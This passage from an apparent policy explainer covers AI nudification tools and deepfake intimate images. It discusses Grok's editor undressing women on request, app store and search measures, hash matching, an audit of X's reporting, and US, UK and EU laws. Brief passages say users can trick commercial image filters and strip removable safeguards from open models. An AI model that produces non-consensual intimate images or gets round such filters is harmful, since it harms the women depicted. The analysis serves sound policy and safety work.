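Outside pressure led Apple and Google to act. Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple announced rules against apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rules against hidden features. Google suspended apps and restricted more search terms. But both companies had already removed dozens of apps after the January report, and the group still found 135 in October. Apps that the stores had removed also kept working on the test phones. Apple has leverage over larger companies too. NBC News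 reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store.

Search engines can lead people to the images as well as the tools. Genevieve Oh, who later counted Grok's images, ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures in 2023. When she combined a name with the word "deepfake", the first page included a deepfake pornography site 99.69% of the time. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such results and show warnings. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for nudification tools on Instagram. Blocking these advertisements and ranking the sites lower in search results would probably deter casual users more than committed ones, who can get links from forums, but no one has yet measured the effect on abuse.

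Many nudification websites rely on the same few infrastructure companies. Indicator examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, while 53 used Google's login service. A few companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites at once. That might work better than cutting off one site, as happened to MrDeepFakes. Its closure didn't reduce activity on the other sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed. But nobody has tried to disrupt so many sites at once, and the operators could look for less cooperative providers.

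The 47 attorneys general made a similar appeal to card companies and other payment services. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that such restrictions have had limited effects on other kinds of harmful content, because sellers switch to cryptocurrency, minor advertising networks or payment through another site. The inconvenience could still deter nudification customers, many of whom want a cheap result with little effort, but it would not affect people who run free models at home.

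### How hash matching blocks a known image

A platform can block uploads of a known image without keeping a copy of it. It stores a perceptual hash, a short code that describes the image's broad pattern. Unlike the hash in a provenance record, this code is designed to stay almost the same when the image is compressed or resized.

In a much simplified version, a program divides a picture into eight areas and measures the brightness of each. It writes 1 for each area brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each of the others.

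| Picture | Brightness of the eight areas | Code | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fake of Anna | 200, 180, 90, 60, 210, 120, 70, 50 | 11001000 | 0 |
| The same fake, compressed | 197, 183, 92, 58, 208, 124, 71, 49 | 11001100 | 1 |
| A new fake in another scene | 80, 190, 170, 160, 200, 90, 180, 60 | 01111010 | 4 |

Platforms can compute a short code from each uploaded picture and block the upload if its code nearly matches that of a known abusive picture. This catches compressed copies of the known picture but not new fakes. The code holds too little information to restore the picture in any detail. StopNCII, a service for adults, computes the code on the victim's own device and sends only the code to participating companies. Services use PhotoDNA in a similar way to check uploads against known child sexual abuse material.

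A new edit avoids a match because it is a different picture, even if it shows the same woman. The abuser can make another in seconds, and each one needs a new code. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) that altering an existing fake can also be enough to avoid a match. A platform could accept looser matches, but it would then block more innocent pictures, possibly including Anna's real beach photo if the edit changed only her clothes.

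Hash matching also works only on services that take part, and only after somebody has found a copy of the image. CSAM is illegal wherever it appears, but a nude of an adult may have been posted with her consent, and platforms can't tell from the picture alone.

### What happens when a victim reports an image

Li and colleagues tested how X handles reports. They made nude pictures of five women who don't exist, checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that the pictures resembled no real person, and posted each one ten times from new accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts under X's rule against non-consensual nudity, in the name of the woman shown, and the other 25 as copyright violations.

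X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the other reported pictures in three weeks and didn't respond to those reports. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group. The other five accounts faced no consequences, although X's rules called for permanent suspension.

The 50 reports were not fully independent, because X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. Counting ten decisions, one for each woman and type of report, is safer. Even then, the chance of such a perfect split would be only 1 in 252 if the type of report made no difference. The audit also covers only one platform in 2024, its posts had about eight views each, and all five women were young and white. X's nudity form requires official identification, which may have complicated reports from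 invented people. Still, X was able to remove such pictures within a day.

Copyright is still a poor solution for most victims. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so Anna may be able to use it if the fake is based on her selfie, but not if a friend took the photo. She also has to give her full name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the image. A stranger who made a fake nude of her would then know where she lives. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, argues that the American copyright procedure is ineffective for intimate images.

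Since 19 May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but reporting options still vary. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that Google Search had a specific option for reporting content that falsely shows the user in a sexual act, while Bluesky accepted reports only from logged-in users.

A deadline also leaves victims with most of the work. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the audit's lead author says that survivors still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear. In interviews summarised by Fontana and colleagues, survivors describe the reporting process as opaque, hostile and ineffective.

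Platforms could find copies of a reported image themselves, so that victims don't have to report each one. In preliminary tests for the audit, a successful copyright report to X removed only the reported post and left identical copies online, even on the same account. X could have found those copies by computing a hash of the image when it accepted the first report.

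## What does the law forbid, and does it work?

Companies can skip most of the measures described so far unless a law requires them. Lawmakers have passed many such laws since 2023, most of them about synthetic intimate images. The older ones apply to people who share the images, and newer ones also apply to platforms and the makers of tools.

### People who make or share the images

Suppose one of Anna's colleagues turns her beach photo into a fake nude. Whether he has committed a crime depends on the country and, in many places, on whether he shows the picture to anyone.

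The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are made or altered with software and which a reasonable person couldn't tell from real images. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, that the person hadn't chosen to expose in public what the image shows, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery can bring up to 18 months, or 30 if it shows a minor.

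Anna's colleague therefore breaks this law only if he publishes the picture or threatens to. He may not break it at all if the fake is too crude to pass for a photo, although such a picture can still humiliate her. State laws fill some of the gaps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reviews 63 of them and points out that several punish the creation of such images without clearly defining who the creator is, which could be the person who types the request, the website that runs the model or the company that trained it.

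England and Wales also banned sharing first. Since 31 January 2024 it has been an offence there to share a picture that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without their consent. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*. Making such a picture without sharing it stayed legal because the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended against making it an offence. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains the Commission's reasoning that only publication, or the fear of it, seemed to cause harm.

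Parliament has since changed its mind, and Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. It is also an offence to request such an image, for example by posting on 4chan or tagging Grok under a woman's photo.

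These offences took effect in early 2026. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says that critics had accused the government of delay and that the controversy over Grok prompted it to act.

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares several countries' approaches. The table shows maximum prison sentences for synthetic intimate images of adults.

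| Country | Making one | Sharing one | Keeping or watching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Take It Down Act | Not covered | 2 years | Not covered |
| England and Wales | An offence that only magistrates' courts can try | 6 months for the basic offence | Not covered |
| South Korea | 7 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Australia, federal law | Not covered unless the maker also shares it | 6 years, or 7 for someone who also made it | Not covered |

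South Korea is unusual in also punishing people who view the images. That could reduce demand, but it also puts many people at risk of prosecution, including members of a group chat who open a picture somebody else posted. Maximum sentences are a poor guide to the sentences courts impose, and they don't show how often the police find the person responsible.

None of these offences would cover the White House's altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which added tears but no nudity. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader protection. It would use copyright law to give people a right against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body, with exceptions for satire and parody. Anna could then demand the removal of a picture that showed her crying, without proving that it was sexual or defamatory. But courts would have to settle many more disputes about what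 counts as satire.

### Platforms and the 48-hour deadline

Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must identify the image, state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent to its publication, and include a signature and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

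Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This should help with the problem found on X, where copies stayed online after a successful copyright report. But a new fake made from the same beach photo isn't an identical copy, so Anna would have to report it separately.

The British government has chosen the same deadline. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, another law firm's summary, describes an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that obliges platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, so that victims don't have to keep chasing them. The amendment's text, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), also requires search engines to offer a faster complaints procedure to people who have reported such images. The bill has become law, but its parts take effect on different dates, so the deadline may not apply yet.

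Meanwhile, Ofcom can use its existing powers under the Online Safety Act. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on such material. The rules cover AI-generated material, and fines can reach 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

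The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for dealing with reports of illegal content. Platforms must do so in a timely and diligent way, which leaves room to argue about any particular delay. The largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

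Risk duties can prevent harm that a removal deadline only limits. A 48-hour rule would have applied to each of Grok's pictures only after somebody reported it, and by then everyone in the thread could have seen it. A proper risk assessment would have considered the editor before X introduced it. However, Anna can easily tell when 48 hours have passed, while only a regulator with access to company documents can judge a risk assessment.

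### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has also banned the tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contained no such ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The text also postponed other parts of the AI Act, so the vote doesn't show how many members opposed the ban.

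The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation. By this test, Anna doesn't consent to a fake nude by posting a beach photo, and agreeing to one fake nude doesn't allow a second. If a partner pressures her into consenting, her consent isn't free. A separate clause bans systems that generate CSAM, for which no consent is possible.

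A company that offers an AI system can break the ban in two ways. The simpler one is to offer a system intended for making such material. The other extends the ban to general-purpose editors, and two conditions must both hold:

1. The system's design, training or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this result and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

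The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable tricks. Here is how the rules would probably apply to some typical systems:

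| System | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A website that advertises undressing women in photos | Banned, unless it has reliable means of collecting and proving the consent of the person shown |
| A general editor that undresses people on a plain request | Banned until the company adds adequate safeguards |
| A general editor with state-of-the-art filters that one user manages to trick | Allowed, if the company corrects the weakness |
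| An app for trying on clothes that never shows intimate parts | Allowed |

However, much of what Grok's users did on X falls outside the ban. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly naked people unless they show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An editor may therefore put Anna in a bikini without her consent, even if the user wants to humiliate her. The Take It Down Act has much the same limit. English law is somewhat broader because it also covers intimate parts concealed only by underwear.

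The regulation could also cause arguments about face swaps. It doesn't count a change to existing material as manipulation if the change neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown. Putting Anna's face on an actress in a pornographic video does neither, so the exception, read literally, could cover the original form of deepfake abuse. A court would probably reject that reading, because the swap generates a new image of Anna engaged in sexual activity, and because the regulation's examples of exempt changes are harmless, such as a new background or more contrast. The Commission's guidelines could settle the question.

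Users of an AI system break the ban only if they intend to make the prohibited material. The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so Anna's colleague probably wouldn't break it by making the picture at home. He would be subject to national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive gives all member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who makes an image and keeps it to himself.

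### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €700 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which may be less than it earns in a year. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw its product, which would hurt such a business more than the fine.

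National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has powers over systems built into very large platforms. Grok's website and app should therefore now come under EU supervision, along with the version on X.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains that people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about whether nudification apps are available or promoted on their services and what they have done about it. This could have more effect than pursuing each app separately, since most users find the apps through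 app stores and search engines.

### Duties to mark and disclose altered images

Article 50 of the AI Act creates two duties that apply to far more than sexual images. One requires companies that provide image generators or editors to mark the output with a watermark or another signal that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the picture, are exempt. Brightening Anna's photo would probably need no mark, but adding tears to her face would.

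The other duty requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose that AI generated or altered any deepfake they publish. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects, places and events as well as people, so a European landlord who uses AI to add damage to a photo of a table would have to disclose the change. A European ministry that published a picture like the altered photo of Armstrong would too. Obvious satire and art need only a discreet notice.

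These rules should help viewers who might otherwise believe a false picture, if the marks survive and platforms display them. They help victims of synthetic intimate images much less, because a label doesn't undo the humiliation. People who make fakes for personal use are exempt from the disclosure duty, and fraudsters are unlikely to comply with it.

### Tools in British and American law

Since 29 June, it has been a crime in Britain to make, adapt, supply or offer a nudification tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anything "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", including a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier provided it for that use, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its product a photo editor in the terms of service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and managers who agreed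 to the offence are liable along with the company.

Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The websites that Gibson and colleagues examined would be unlikely to qualify, since none of them checked for consent.

British law seems harder to apply to general-purpose editors than the EU ban, because a reasonable person wouldn't normally think a company supplies an ordinary photo editor for making nudes, even if its filters are poor. Other parts of the Act may fill that gap. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, these parts create an offence of developing or providing chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and let ministers make rules about illegal AI-generated material.

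The Act also bans tools for making CSAM, but that offence had not taken effect by late July 2026. Ministers can authorise organisations to possess such tools for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Without such an exception, a safety researcher could commit a crime by checking what a model can produce.

The Take It Down Act doesn't cover tools, so American officials have mostly relied on general laws. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, partly under California's law on unfair business practices. His office said in June 2025 that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. Virginia and Oregon are using consumer protection law in their cases over Grok. This approach doesn't need a new statute, but each case takes time, and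 a site blocked in one state may still be available in another.

| | European Union | England and Wales | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools made for nudification | Banned since 2 December 2026 | A crime to supply since 29 June 2026 | Not covered |
| General-purpose editors | Banned if they lack adequate safeguards | Covered if a reasonable person would say the company supplies them for this use | Not covered |
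| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 3 years in prison, a fine, or both | None for tools |

### Has the law reduced the abuse?

The closest thing to a test of the American law is a study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro that followed three pornography forums around the time MrDeepFakes closed. The site shut down about a week after Congress passed the Take It Down Act, so the researchers treated the two as a single event. They examined whether people then posted and requested fewer deepfakes elsewhere.

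The researchers used a synthetic control because a forum might be growing anyway, so simply comparing the weeks before and after the event could mislead. For each forum, they combined its sections for ordinary pornography into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best match is 60% of section A plus 40% of section B. If those sections later have 100 and 200 posts a week, the estimate for the deepfake section without the event is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140. If it actually has 180, the estimated effect is an increase of 40 posts a week.

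Since activity rose above the estimate on all three forums, the new law and the closure together evidently didn't scare these users away.

This result is limited evidence of the law's effect. The study can't separate the effect of the Act from that of MrDeepFakes's closure, which may have sent users to the other forums. Activity could also have risen on every remaining site while falling overall. If MrDeepFakes had lost 100 posts a week and the other sites had gained 70, the total would still have fallen by 30. The comparison also assumes that the event didn't affect ordinary pornography on the same forums.

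Timing matters even more, because the study covers 48 weeks around the spring of 2025 and so must have ended before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline. It tested how users reacted to a new criminal law and a well-publicised closure, but it couldn't test the removal duty. Its data also came from dedicated forums, whose users are probably harder to deter than a teenager with a nudification app.

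Researchers could test the removal duty by repeating the audit in which X ignored reports of non-consensual nudity. If X now removed such pictures within two days, the law would be the likely reason. Measuring the effect of the British and EU rules on tools will be harder, because nobody has a reliable count of the images people make in private. Visits to nudification websites from each country would be a useful substitute, though users can hide their location.

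### Is the safeguard standard too vague?

Critics of the EU ban can fairly ask what "reasonable and adequate" means. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful requests of all kinds. The regulation doesn't specify whether a similar rate for nudification would be enough, or whether companies would need 99% or 99.99%. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that users can get around even OpenAI's and Google's filters.

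Whether a filter met a fixed percentage would depend on which requests the tester chose, and companies could tune their filters to the test. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as filters improve. The Commission has also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The uncertainty is greatest for open-weight models. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, warned that holding developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Koever replies that the new rules take this into account, because anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version. But the regulation protects the original developer only if the misuse requires "significant technical modification". Retraining a model probably counts, but deleting a filter that came with it might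 not, in which case a developer who relies on a removable filter could still break the ban. The guidelines need to clarify this.

### Could the laws suppress lawful images?

The 48-hour rule gives American platforms a strong reason to remove images before checking whether the requests are valid. Failing to remove an image can cost a platform more than $50,000 per violation, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that people would use it to take down lawful speech. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Unlike American copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest a removal, and no specific penalty for false requests.

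Supporters can reply that intimate images are a narrow category and fairly easy to recognise, unlike defamation or hate speech. Also, if a platform wrongly removes a lawful nude, the person who posted it loses an audience for a while, whereas if it wrongly leaves up a fake nude of Anna, strangers can save copies that she will never be able to delete. This is a good argument for removing images quickly, but not against allowing appeals afterwards, which would fix much of the problem without slowing any removal.

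The EU's ban raises a different question of free expression, because it stops people from making certain pictures at all. In the regulation's introductory text, the EU defends this as a justified and narrow limit. The ban applies only to realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented, not to cartoons or physically impossible bodies. A satirist can still draw a politician naked but can't lawfully use an AI system to produce a convincing nude photo of them. This limit on satire seems small compared with the harm such pictures do to women in politics.

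### Can the law reach foreign websites and anonymous users?

The owners of many nudification websites hide their identities and operate from abroad. Koever doubts that European authorities can do much about obscure online providers. An operator with no money or staff in the EU may ignore a fine. The British offence applies abroad only to UK nationals and to organisations formed under UK law.

The companies these sites depend on are easier to reach. Under the British Act, a hosting company isn't liable for storing a nudification tool it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it keeps that protection only if it promptly removes the tool or blocks access to it. A letter from the police could therefore be enough to make a host act. Because most of the sites Indicator examined use Amazon or Cloudflare, a few letters could affect many of them.

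Individual users are hard to find for similar reasons. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, missing platform data and national borders can hinder British investigations into images made with Grok. The law works best when the victim already knows who did it, as with Anna's colleague or a pupil at the same school. Police can then look for the picture on that person's phone.

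### Why pass new laws before enforcing the old ones?

Regulators have been slow to use the powers they already had, as the unfinished investigations into Grok show. Vergnolle questions whether another ban will help.

Older laws left gaps. Before 2026, making a fake nude in England without sharing it was legal, and so was selling a tool to make one. The Digital Services Act covers platforms, so it gave the European Commission little power over a nudification website or Grok's own app. People can now also sue a provider under the AI Act instead of waiting for a regulator.

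But authorities also need people to enforce the new laws. The Home Office published its guidance for police on nudification tools, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms, will enforce the ban. According to Koever, it has received more than 40 new posts for AI work, and those employees also have to cover the rest of the AI Act.
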